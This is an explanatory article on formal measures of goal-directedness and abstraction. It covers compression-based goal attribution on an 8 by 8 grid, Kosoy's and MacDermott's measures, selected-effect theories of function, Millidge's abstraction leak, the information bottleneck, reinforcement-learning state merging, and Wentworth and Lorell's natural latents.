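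### A policy on an 8 by 8 grid

For example, a hypothetical robot on an 8 by 8 grid can move up, down, left or right. Its policy specifies one move for each of the 64 cells. Each move takes 2 bits to specify, so listing all the moves takes 128 bits.

Now suppose the robot always takes a shortest path to one particular cell. Naming the cell takes 6 bits. Assume for illustration that a planner, a program that turns any target cell into a full set of moves, takes 40 bits, including a rule for choosing between equally short paths. Describing the robot's behavior as "go to this cell" then takes 46 bits in total, 82 fewer than listing the moves directly.

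If the robot departs from the planner's move in some cells, the description has to list those cells. Each exception takes 6 bits to identify the cell and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits to specify which of the other three moves the robot makes, or about 7.6 bits altogether.

| Random deviations | Bits using the goal | Saving over the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 82 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 44.1 |
| 10 | 121.8 | 6.2 |
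| 11 | 129.4 | −1.4 |

At 11 deviations, including the goal no longer makes the description shorter. As with Dennett's dots, a better code can raise this limit. The list above uses bits to record the order of the deviations, which is unnecessary. A code that ignores the order still saves bits at 16 deviations, but not at 17. The number of deviations at which the robot stops having a goal therefore depends on how they are encoded.

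*Goals and short descriptions* makes a similar contrast for an agent in a maze. A simple reward function compresses the agent's policy, but one with no recognizable pattern is about as long as the lookup table it replaces.

A description based on a goal can be shorter than the table and still not be the shortest. A robot that moves left in every cell can be described in perhaps a dozen bits, and "it wants to reach the left edge" would take more. Wentworth's condition excludes this robot because it compares the argmax program with every other kind of program, and here a program without a goal is shorter. In practice, the verdict depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for shorter programs of other kinds.

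### Weighing a goal against random policies

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, compares the length of a goal with the difficulty of achieving it. *PreDCA*, a summary of her proposal for how an AI could identify its user and work out what that user wants, contains a formula for inferring a goal from a policy:

weight of goal U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) ÷ P(a random policy does at least as well)

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the goal U, and "at least as well" means at least as well as the observed policy, judged by U. The denominator resembles Yudkowsky's measure, but applied to policies instead of outcomes. A goal gets more weight if it is simple and if few policies achieve it as well as the observed policy does.

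The chance that a random policy takes a shortest path to the target from every cell of the grid is (1/4)^14 × (1/2)^49, or 1 in 2^77. Fourteen other cells share a row or column with the target, and in each of them only one of the four moves shortens the path. In the remaining 49 cells, two of the four moves do, and at the target itself any move is acceptable. Naming the target takes 6 bits, leaving aside the fixed number of bits needed to specify a language for goals, which is 71 fewer than the 77 bits that correspond to the policy's probability.

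Kosoy's formula penalizes both overfitted goals and empty ones. Only 1 random policy in 2^128 achieves the goal "do exactly what this table says", but the goal takes 128 bits to state, so its net score is zero. The goal "do anything at all" takes almost no bits to state, but every policy achieves it, so it also scores zero.

A reader of the summary worried that overfitting could return if the comparison were with random sequences of actions. Suppose an observer shows the robot randomly chosen cells one at a time and records its moves. A random move matches the table a quarter of the time, so each observation adds 2 bits to the score of the copying goal. Each observation adds an average of only 77/64 (about 1.2) bits to the score of the goal of reaching the target, so the copying goal scores higher after about 153 observations.

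The reply was that complicated policies should count for less in the comparison. If random policies come from a distribution that favours short programs, a 128-bit copy of the table turns up with a probability of at least about 2^(−128), however long the observer watches, so the copying goal can never score much above zero. The same change limits the real goal. The planner is assumed to take 40 bits and the target takes 6, so a random program reaches the target with a probability of at least about 2^(−46). Subtracting the 6 bits for the target leaves a net score of at most 40 bits, the length of the planner, so the score reflects the work of turning a target into moves.

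Measuring complexity by program length alone creates a problem for clever systems. A planner that tries every possibility is a short program, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish, so every policy it could find counts as simple. One of Kosoy's remedies is to count computing time and memory as well as program length. A policy is then complex if finding it takes a great deal of computation, so a strong player of a hard game can score well.

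### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a statistical test. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues, allowing for some mistakes. The test starts with even odds between device and agent, calculates how probable each kind of model makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule.

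Three of Dennett's examples illustrate when a purpose should be the simpler description of a system. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, so physics is the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is far simpler than a list of its weights.

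In the experiment, researchers moved an object around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, the object's next move could depend only on the kind of cell directly ahead and its last move, which gives 24 possible situations. The agent models could have any of the four balloons as a goal. The table gives the code length of each path under the two kinds of model, converted here from natural logarithms to bits.

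| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, narrowly |

The indirect route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach, and an object that only reacted to what was in front of it would probably not have got there. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only if the agent model allows occasional changes of goal. Without such changes, the agent description takes 132.9 bits and the test favors the device model. The test gives a 0.92 probability that a device produced the random moves, although neither model describes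 them in fewer than the 200 bits that 100 arbitrary moves require.

In another run the object followed the walls, and the test favoured describing it as a device. The published figures for that run don't quite agree with one another, but they all favour the device. The agent models did not include the goal of avoiding walls, which a person might attribute to the object, and the rule "turn right at a wall" is at least as simple an explanation. Because the researchers chose every path and allowed only four goals, the experiment shows that the calculation gives sensible answers in clear cases. It provides little evidence of how well the method would pick out agents among real systems.

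The test also has a limit like the one on Kosoy's measure. If the device models include every computable program, some of them contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however long somebody watches it. Orseau and colleagues suggest taking computing time into account here too.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, without comparing its predictions to those of a device model. The method takes a candidate utility function and finds the most random policy for each achievable level of success. These policies represent agents of every degree of skill, with no assumptions beyond the goal. The score is the number of bits (or natural-log units) that the best-fitting policy saves when predicting the behaviour, compared with guessing uniformly.

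Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 in natural-log units (0.28 bits). A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 (1 bit), the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because always missing it is no more likely to happen by chance than always finding it.

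Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the method finds the level of skill that fits best. This removes the arbitrary scale α that made Wentworth's savings hard to compare between agents. The score is also zero for anything the system cannot affect. On the 8 by 8 grid, if each cell counts once as a separate one-move decision, the robot that always takes a shortest path scores 77 bits in total, which equals the surprise in Kosoy's denominator. But the score includes no penalty for the length of the goal.

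Without that penalty, the choice of candidate goals matters a great deal. If the candidates include every utility function over the robot's own moves, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, even one read off a table of random numbers. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as where the robot ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would be uninformative.

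They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent has to reach one corner while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. In the first experiment, they made the agent act at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. Its score fell towards zero as the randomness increased, both for the true goal and for the best goal a small neural network could find. In the second, they used optimal agents and enlarged the target from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher, because the agents headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to have a narrower goal than the one they had been given.

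The measure covers only the situations the agent encounters, so two policies that differ in a single early move may end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores.

### Beliefs, and what happens when actions change their effects

We often can't predict what a system will do from its goal unless we also know its beliefs. If the mouse wants cheese but is mistaken about which side the cheese is on, it will go the wrong way every time. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), by Simon McGregor, timorl and Nathaniel Virgo, attributes both goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, which are systems whose behaviour is partly random. The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses coinduction, a mathematical approach suited to processes that may never end.

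Adding beliefs to the description makes it possible to treat mistakes as reasonable, but different combinations of goals and beliefs can then fit the same behavior. A robot that walks to the north-east corner might want cheese and believe that the cheese is there, or want water and believe that the water is there. Its movements show only that it wants something it believes is in the corner. Further evidence is needed to identify the goal and the belief, such as what the robot does if it finds the corner empty.

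All of these methods face a different problem if they look only at what a system does in one fixed world. Suppose one robot runs the planner and another looks up the same moves in a stored table. Because the robots behave identically, a description of their behaviour can't distinguish them. Now suppose someone rewires both robots' controls so that "left" means "right", and gives both robots this information. The planner finds a new set of moves, while the table stays the same. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define agents as systems that would change their policy if they knew that their actions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition.

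*Agent*, a statement of one research programme's working model, goes further and requires the system to have particular internal parts: a boundary, inputs and outputs, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The planning robot might qualify, but the robot with the table would not, even though somebody probably used a planner to fill in the table. Wentworth's proposal applies to both robots because it concerns only what a thing looks optimized for.

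### Function as a history of selection

The main rival view is that a thing's purpose depends on its history. On the selected-effect theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but animals with hearts survived and reproduced because of the pumping. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and thumping is a side effect.

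Ruth Millikan and other philosophers use this theory to explain how thoughts can be about things, an approach called teleosemantics. On this account, something in a brain represents a thing in the world if its function is to keep track of that thing. Petersen's example in the dialogue is a frog that shoots out its tongue at flies but sometimes catches drifting debris. Catching debris is a mistake, even on a day when the frog catches nothing else, because selection shaped the mechanism to catch flies.

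The theory's great advantage is that it accounts for failure. A heart in cardiac arrest pumps nothing, but it belongs to a lineage of hearts that exist because their ancestors pumped. Its function is therefore still to pump, and we can say it is failing without finding any trace of pumping in the present heart.

Wentworth's proposal works less well for severe failure. On the grid, a robot with five wrong moves still counts as optimized for reaching the target, and its mistakes are exceptions to an otherwise clear pattern. But if a factory copies a working policy so badly that 20 moves come out wrong, the goal no longer shortens the description, even with the better code. By this proposal, the robot then has no purpose to fail at. A selected-effect theorist who extended the theory to copied machines would say, as the factory's customers surely would, that the robot is for reaching the target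 and does it badly.

One partial remedy is to compress the structure of the thing instead of its behaviour. A stopped heart still has chambers and one-way valves, which are much easier to describe as parts of a pump. The other is to let the description refer to things already known. An observer who knows about normal hearts can describe a badly deformed one as a heart with certain defects. This is shorter than describing it from scratch, just as "a copy of that policy with 20 errors" is shorter than a new table. This works, but the standard for what counts as a defect now comes from the other hearts, and we compare the deformed heart with them largely because they share a history.

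### A heart from the swamp

The selected-effect theory has trouble with things that have the right structure but the wrong history. Philosophers imagine a chance event in a swamp that assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person (Kumar, in the dialogue). The copy's heart pumps blood, but it isn't a product of selection, so on the selected-effect theory it has no function. If teleosemantics is right, the copy also has no thoughts, and when it says the swamp smells, its words aren't about the swamp.

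Many philosophers accept these conclusions, but Kumar and Petersen find them hard to believe. Kumar thinks the case shows why a heart's origin can't be what gives it the purpose of pumping blood, since the swamp heart has the same arrangement of matter as an ordinary heart but a different origin.

Wentworth's proposal gives the answer Kumar wants. The two hearts are identical, so any program that generates one also generates the other. If the shortest such program contains an argmax over pumping, both hearts are for pumping. An observer who then inferred that the swamp heart had evolved would be wrong, but that error would not make the description any longer.

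The same reasoning has a less welcome result if the accident produces only a lump of muscle, molecule for molecule the same as a heart too deformed to ever beat. A selected-effect theorist can say that the deformed heart is malfunctioning and that the lump is just a lump. Wentworth has to treat the two alike in isolation, but he can distinguish them by their surroundings, since the deformed heart sits among vessels and lungs that make sense only with a pump. That difference disappears if the accident also produces the rest of the body. In that case it seems natural enough to call the lump a failed heart, which suggests that structure accounts for more of our judgements about function than the selected-effect theory allows.

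Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the dialogue, doubts that a theory useful for AI safety needs to cover swamp creatures, because they are so improbable. But he dislikes treating biological evolution as the source of all purpose. Nobody has proved that agency can arise only from evolution, and much of how evolution works on Earth, such as the details of the genetic code, looks like chance.

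Finally, Petersen isn't sure that being well modelled as optimized for pumping means the swamp heart is supposed to pump. On the grid, five exceptions take about 38 bits to encode whether one calls them mistakes or part of a slightly different goal, so the code's length gives no reason to prefer either description. Kumar suggested that things that serve purposes people care about are supposed to keep working in the conditions people care about. Petersen couldn't quite follow this. It also makes the standard depend on what people care about, though Kumar had set out to find it in the heart itself.

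The selected-effect theory doesn't clearly do better here. Ancestral hearts spread because they pumped, but that is a fact about causes, and Petersen himself calls it contentious whether nature contains any further fact about what hearts are supposed to do. The history does provide a standard that stays the same however badly a particular heart performs. Wentworth's standard can weaken as the thing being judged gets worse, because it comes from that thing or from whatever the observer already knows.

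## Abstraction as compression relative to a goal

Saying that a heart is for pumping blood leaves out most other facts about it. The purpose also helps decide which facts to omit, since someone who cares about pumping needs to know about the valves but not the colour. On one view, all abstraction works like this, and a summary is good or bad only relative to its use.

### Summaries that answer a set of queries

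Millidge (2021) turns this view into a definition in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*. An abstraction of a system is a small set of summaries that can be used to answer a chosen set of queries about it. One of his examples is a mass moving along a frictionless plane. A real mass and plane contain trillions of atoms, but the abstraction needs only a few numbers, such as the object's mass, position and velocity, and the angle of the plane. The abstract plane has no friction, while real planes do, so the abstraction is not just a coarse description of a real plane.

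Whether that falsehood matters depends on the query. If the friction coefficient is 0.01, the acceleration of a block sliding down a 30-degree slope is less than 2 per cent below what the abstraction predicts. On level ground, however, the abstraction predicts that a moving block will slide forever, when friction would eventually stop it.

To score a summary, Millidge has to specify what someone who knows only the summary should expect. Let x be the full state of the system and a the summary. Many probability distributions over x are compatible with a. He picks the one with the highest entropy, m(a), because it assumes nothing beyond a. He then compares the answers it gives with the real ones:

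leak of a = Σ p(Q) × D_KL(real answers to Q ‖ answers to Q from m(a))

The sum runs over the queries, p(Q) is the weight of query Q, and D_KL is the KL divergence. "Leak" comes from a saying among programmers that all abstractions leak, meaning that some hidden detail always affects the result. An abstraction is perfect for a set of queries if its leak is zero.

Suppose the weather is rainy or dry, windy or calm, and warm or cold, and all eight combinations are equally likely. A full description takes 3 bits. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only 1 bit, for whether it is raining. If it is raining today, m(a) gives each of the four rainy states a probability of 1/4. The leak is zero for the query "is it raining?" and 1 bit for "is it windy?", because m(a) gives the true answer to the second query a probability of 1/2. If 90% of queries are about rain and 10% are about wind,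 the average leak is 0.1 bits.

Different decisions require different summaries of the same weather.

| Decision | Groups of states to tell apart | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to carry an umbrella | Rainy; dry | 1 |
| Whether to sail, if sailing needs only wind | Windy; calm | 1 |
| Both of the above | Rainy and windy; rainy and calm; dry and windy; dry and calm | 2 |
| Whether to sail, if sailing needs wind and no rain | Dry and windy; everything else | 0.81 |
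| Whether to carry an umbrella, and whether to sail in dry wind | Rainy; dry and windy; dry and calm | 1.5 |

None of these decisions depends on temperature, so the agent can discard it without making any of them worse. The sailor who dislikes rain needs to know only whether the day is both dry and windy, not the rain and the wind separately. If that sailor must also decide whether to take an umbrella, the two decisions together require 1.5 bits, less than 1 + 0.81, because both depend on whether it rains.

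The hardest query is to reproduce the full state, which here takes all 3 bits. Millidge shows that when this is the only query, finding the abstraction with the smallest leak amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method. He therefore presents his theory as a generalization of classical statistics to cases where we want answers to certain questions rather than the data themselves. At the other extreme, a query with the same answer for every state can be answered perfectly from any summary.

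For continuous quantities, the definition depends on which variables we choose. Suppose we know only that the sides of a cube are at most 2 cm long. If we maximize entropy over the length of a side, all lengths are equally likely, and the side has a 1/2 chance of being under 1 cm. If we maximize entropy over the volume instead, the chance is 1/8. When the side really is under 1 cm, the leak for that query is 1 bit by the first calculation and 3 bits by the second. We therefore have to choose the variables before measuring the leak, much as we have to choose a reference machine before measuring Kolmogorov complexity.

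The KL divergence is also infinite whenever a summary rules out the true answer. The frictionless plane would therefore score infinitely badly on queries about exact accelerations, however small the error. Millidge permits avoiding this either by allowing for measurement error in the queries or by replacing the KL divergence with another measure of difference.

### The information bottleneck

The leak tells us how good a summary is but not how long to make it. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, balances the two. It uses mutual information, I(X;Z), the number of bits by which learning Z reduces the entropy of X on average. Let X be the full data, Y the variable that matters, and Z a summary made from X alone. The method chooses Z to minimize

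I(X;Z) − β × I(Z;Y).

The first term penalizes the summary for the information it keeps about X, which equals the entropy of Z if X completely determines Z. The second term rewards the summary for information about Y, and β sets how many bits of summary each bit about Y is worth.

In *Q-Search Trees*, Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2019) explain that as β approaches zero, only compression matters, and the best summary Z is the same whatever the data. As β goes to infinity, Z must keep everything X reveals about Y, but it can still drop the rest. An empty summary remains optimal for any β up to 1, because Z can't contain more bits about Y than about X.

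For the umbrella decision, Y is whether it is raining. An empty summary scores 0, a summary with only the rain scores 1 − β, and one with both the rain and the wind scores 2 − β. Lower scores are better, so including the rain improves the score when β exceeds 1, while adding the wind always worsens it.

When X predicts Y only imperfectly, each bit of information about Y takes more bits of information about X. For example, suppose a sailor can predict the afternoon's wind only from the morning's, and the two match nine times in ten. Remembering the morning's wind takes 1 bit and provides 0.53 bits about the afternoon's, so it is worth remembering only if β is above about 1.9.

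Larsson and colleagues apply the method to maps for robots with limited memory or computing power. In *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Resource-Constrained Agents via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2021), they start with a satellite image of 128 by 128 cells. X is a cell, Y is whether the ground in that cell is high or at sea level, and the cell's shading gives the probability that it is high. The simplified maps are quadtrees, which divide a square into four smaller squares, then divide some of those again, and so on. They set a minimum amount of information about elevation, instead of choosing β, and find the most compressed quadtree that keeps at least that much. The full map has 0.443 bits of information about elevation, converted here from natural-log units.

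| Nodes kept | Information about elevation | Share of the full map's information |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 0.396 bits | 89% |
| 18.5% | 0.432 bits | 97% |
| 41.8% | 0.442 bits | 99.7% |

Dividing a square provides no information if its four quarters have the same chance of being high ground, so uniform areas stay merged and most of the detail goes to places like coastlines. Increasing the map from 18.5 to 41.8 per cent of the nodes recovers only another 2.4 per cent of the information. The researchers demonstrated the method on one image, and no robot used the resulting maps to plan a route. They also chose elevation as the relevant variable, so the purpose of the summary came from them rather than from the method.

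A summary can keep 89 per cent of the relevant information but much less of the usefulness, because mutual information measures how much the summary reduces uncertainty about Y, not how much is at stake. Suppose a sailor needs to know which of two equally likely directions the wind is blowing from, and whether there will be a dangerous storm, which happens on one day in a hundred whatever the wind direction. The direction accounts for 1 bit of the relevant information and the storm for only 0.08. A summary that gave only the direction would keep 93 per cent of the relevant information, but the sailor might drown without a storm warning.

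### Merging states by the value of actions

One way to include the stakes is to use reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to collect rewards. In the standard model, the agent moves between states by taking actions and receives rewards along the way. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ less than 1. The value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally.

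*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a state abstraction as a function that assigns each state to an abstract state, so several states can merge into one. Abel's example is an agent trying to reach the far end of an empty hallway. If the hallway is 3 cells wide and 20 long, it has 60 states, but the agent's sideways position doesn't matter for reaching the end. Merging each row of 3 cells into one abstract state leaves 20 states and keeps all the information the agent needs.

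A rule that merges states with the same best action can mislead an agent that plans with the merged states. Suppose an agent in a lobby can go through a left door or a right door, and each leads to a room with a button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 10 in the left room and 1 in the right room, and going through the right door gives a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 2. Pressing the button is the best action in both rooms, so the rule merges them into a single room whose button gives an average reward of 5.5. Going left now seems to be worth 5.5 and going right 6.5, so the agent goes right.

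The agent could still follow the policy "go left, then press", which doesn't require distinguishing the two rooms, but planning with the merged model no longer produces that policy. Abel cites a theorem by Lihong Li and colleagues that merging states with the same best action doesn't always preserve the optimal policy, but does if that action also has the same value in all the merged states. Merging is also safe if each action has the same value in all the merged states.

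Exact matches are rare, so Abel also considers merging states if the value of each action differs between them by at most ε. If rewards lie between 0 and RMax, the agent's loss from following the best policy in the merged model is at most

2ε × RMax / (1 − γ)².

The proof assumes rewards of at most 1. Errors of up to ε accumulate over time, so the action values in the merged model are off by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate a poor action and underrate the best one, each by up to this amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Repeating such mistakes at every step multiplies the maximum loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

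This guarantee is weak for agents that care about the distant future. With γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, and the bound is 200ε, so it is informative only if ε is below 0.05. With γ = 0.99, ε must be below 0.005, even though action values can be as high as 100.

Abel's experiments show that merging states often loses less reward than the bound allows. He calculated the optimal action values for several small problems, merged states greedily at different values of ε, and measured the reward of the resulting policies. In Taxi, where a simulated driver collects and delivers a passenger, values of ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without reducing reward. Further merging caused a sharp drop in reward, which Abel attributes to the nature of the task, since a driver who lacks some crucial piece of information never completes the delivery and earns nothing.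 In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so exact merging could not reduce the number of states. Approximate merging reduced it smoothly, and reward fell gradually.

Merging similar states into the smallest possible set of abstract states is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Similarity also isn't transitive, because state A can be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are further apart. Abel's alternative is to divide the range of values into intervals of equal width and merge states whose values fall in the same interval for every action. This is quick, but with four actions it may leave up to 16 times as many abstract states as the smallest possible set.

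There is also a risk of circularity, because the experiments used the optimal action values to decide which states to merge, and an agent that already knows those values doesn't need to simplify the problem. Abel wants abstractions that are easy to find, make decisions easier and still allow good behaviour, and he points out that achieving any two of these is trivial. For example, leaving every state separate takes no effort and loses no reward, but doesn't make decisions easier. He suggests that an agent could estimate the values from similar tasks it has already solved, then use the abstraction in enough later tasks to justify the computation needed to find it.

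Abel then treats the choice of abstraction as a trade between compression and reward. Given an expert to learn from, the aim is to minimize

number of abstract states + β × (average reward lost compared with the expert).

To make this easier to compute, he replaces it with a version of the information bottleneck. This version uses the entropy of the abstract state instead of the number of states, and the average KL divergence between the expert's choices and the agent's instead of lost reward. When β = 0, one abstract state is enough. As β rises, the agent has to imitate the expert more closely.

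The replacement makes sense only if close imitation loses little reward, and Abel gives a bound on the loss that grows with the square root of the average divergence. He states it for any weighting of the states, which is too general, because two drivers might agree at every junction that counts towards the average and choose differently at one that doesn't. His method avoids that problem by weighting states by how often the expert visits them, although the standard argument then adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the bound. The storm is still a problem, because a rare state where a wrong action is disastrous contributes little to an average measured in bits.

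### Whether every abstraction needs a goal

In all of these methods, somebody supplies the queries, the relevant variable or the rewards. The forum post *No Abstraction Without a Goal* makes the stronger claim that abstraction is impossible without a goal. It argues that abstractions keep what is useful and drop what is useless, and that nothing can be useful except relative to some goal. For example, a military scout tells the general how many bombers are in the enemy's hangar but leaves out the bluejays.

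One commenter replied that a scout who reports on birds and ants has still abstracted, just not in a way that helps the general. Useful abstractions must serve a purpose, but it doesn't follow that all abstractions are useful. Another pointed out that one can easily construct a function that discards information for no reason. If such functions don't count as abstractions, the claim is true only by definition.

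The post's author agreed that the report on birds would be an abstraction, and even that all condensation of information is abstraction, but replied that a strange report is evidence of strange goals. If the scout returns with a poem about nature, the general can infer that the scout doesn't much care about winning the war.

There are 4,140 ways to divide the eight weather states into groups, and all but one drop some information. Most are useless to anyone, such as the one that puts warm, windy rain together with cold, calm, dry weather and keeps the other six states apart. We can always invent a goal to suit a grouping, such as winning a bet on which group today's weather belongs to. But if any invented goal will do, we learn nothing from the claim that abstraction is compression relative to a goal, just as we learned nothing about the robot on the grid from the goal "do exactly what this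 table says".

The claim that something must actually have had the goal is false under the post's broad definition of abstraction. A tree's shadow keeps the tree's outline and drops its colour and depth, but nothing selected the outline because it was useful. The claim therefore applies only to useful abstractions. This fits Millidge's definition, because anyone can score any summary against any set of queries. The summary exists without the queries, which only determine how good it is.

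What a system records is still evidence of its goal, at least if designers, evolution or training shaped the system. Suppose an agent cares about exactly one of rain, wind and temperature, and we think each is equally likely. If we see that it records only rain, we can identify its goal, gaining log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. But if nearly every goal an agent might have requires it to track rain, we learn almost nothing about its goal from seeing it do so. As the author says, the concept "tree" helps with many goals, including climbing one to escape a rhino, though not with all possible goals.

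Other comments suggest that the world narrows the choice of summary before any goal comes in. The author had used the example of a digital image, in which each colour value takes 8 bits. Dropping the last bit of each value saves 3 bits per pixel with hardly any visible change, which the author took to show that the image is for human eyes. A commenter answered that physical processes also tend to preserve the leading bits, so two photographs of the same object are more likely to agree on those than on the last ones. Another commenter said that bombers are more useful than bluejays for predicting an area's distant future, because whoever wins the war will decide what happens to the land. The author replied that wanting to know who will own the land already reveals something about one's values. That is true, but many different values would make someone want to know it.

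Millidge offers a general reason why one summary may serve many purposes. When many random influences combine, their details tend to cancel out, leaving a distribution that a few parameters can describe, such as the average energy of a gas. Parameters like this are enough to answer any query that depends only on the overall distribution, such as a scientist's question about the whole box of gas. They are not enough to answer queries about a particular molecule, which is affected mainly by its neighbours. Millidge calls this argument an intuitive sketch, and it still relies on a distinction between kinds of query. Work on natural latents tries to define shared summaries without mentioning queries.

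## Natural latents as abstractions fixed by the world

Wentworth uses distance instead of a list of queries. He argues that to predict things far away from a chunk of the world, an observer needs only a small summary of the chunk, and that this summary depends on how information spreads rather than on what the observer wants. His slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* include the gas law PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a quantity of gas without reference to any particular molecule. Collisions soon scramble nearly everything else about the molecules, so those details have no predictable effect far away.

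The slides also list how strongly some variables move together along each independent direction. The first four values are 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001, so nearly all of the shared variation lies along one direction. Wentworth thinks summaries this small must be common, because science could hardly work if predicting anything required millions of variables.

His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones. The way babies learn words provides some support for it. They learn a new word from a handful of examples, although 20 objects can form about a million different groups and each labelled object gives at most 1 bit of information about which group the word refers to. They must therefore have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. But the hypothesis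 is hard to test while "a wide range" remains undefined, because its defenders can treat any system that lacks a concept as an exception.

### Mediation and redundancy

The slides state the hypothesis but don't prove that anybody must share a concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more limited result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probability to every combination of observations but may explain them differently. Each has a latent, an unobserved variable that accounts for relations among the things they observe. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known the problem that two theories can agree on every prediction and still share no internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers.

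Two properties of a latent matter here.

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so someone who knows the latent learns nothing about one part by looking at the other.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to determine the latent.

A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk alone is enough to measure the temperature very precisely, which gives redundancy. Given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in the two chunks are almost independent, which gives mediation.

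Both properties hold only approximately for a real gas, but they hold exactly in a simple invented case. Suppose two towns, East and West, always get rain at the same time. One fair coin flip decides whether it rains in the morning, and another decides whether it rains in the afternoon. Each town also has its own fair coin flip that decides whether it is windy or calm all day. Each town's record of the day then contains 3 bits (morning rain, afternoon rain and its own wind).

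| Latent variable | Bits | Mediates? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No | Yes |
| Morning rain | 1 | No | Yes |
| Morning and afternoon rain | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Morning and afternoon rain, East's wind | 3 | Yes | No |
| All the rain and wind | 4 | Yes | No |

The two rains together are a natural latent. Omitting the afternoon's rain would leave some agreement between the towns unexplained, while adding East's wind would include something West's record doesn't contain.

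### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

The main theorem is that if one latent mediates between the parts and another is redundant across them, the first determines the second. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but the exact case can be proved with only a little algebra.

Let M be the mediator and R the redundant variable. Because each part alone determines R, we can calculate R from X₁ with some function f₁, or from X₂ with some function f₂, and the answers always agree. Now fix a value m of the mediator and a value r of the redundant variable, and let p be the probability that R = r given M = m. R equals r exactly when f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal r. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given m, the probability that both equal r is the product of the separate probabilities, and each of those is p. Therefore

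p = p × p,

so p is either 0 or 1. Given m, one value of R is certain and the others are impossible, which means that M determines R.

Three facts about natural latents follow.

- A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator.
- A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable. It is therefore the largest redundant variable.
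- Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values.

The first of these facts connects natural latents to compression. A variable that determines another must have at least as much entropy, so any complete explanation of what the parts share takes at least as many bits on average as the natural latent. In the example, every mediator takes at least 2 bits. The natural latent is a lossy compression of the towns' weather because it drops the wind, but it keeps everything that either town's record reveals about the other's.

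The information bottleneck gives the same answer if X is East's record, Y is West's, and β is high enough that the summary must keep all the information East's record contains about West's. The smallest such summary is the two rains, and swapping the towns doesn't change it. Nobody has to pick Y for its relevance in this case, because Y is the other part of the world.

Many pairs of parts have no exact natural latent. Redundancy requires a deterministic constraint between the parts, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty, such as "East's rain equals West's rain". Mediation then requires the parts to be independent given the shared value. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the parts are independent given the value of some such constraint.

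### Translating between Alice and Bob

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates between the same two parts, the theorem implies that Bob's latent determines Alice's, even if Bob's isn't natural. For example, if Bob explains the towns' weather by the two rains and East's wind, he can work out Alice's value by ignoring the wind. Alice can't necessarily work out his, because her latent doesn't include the wind.

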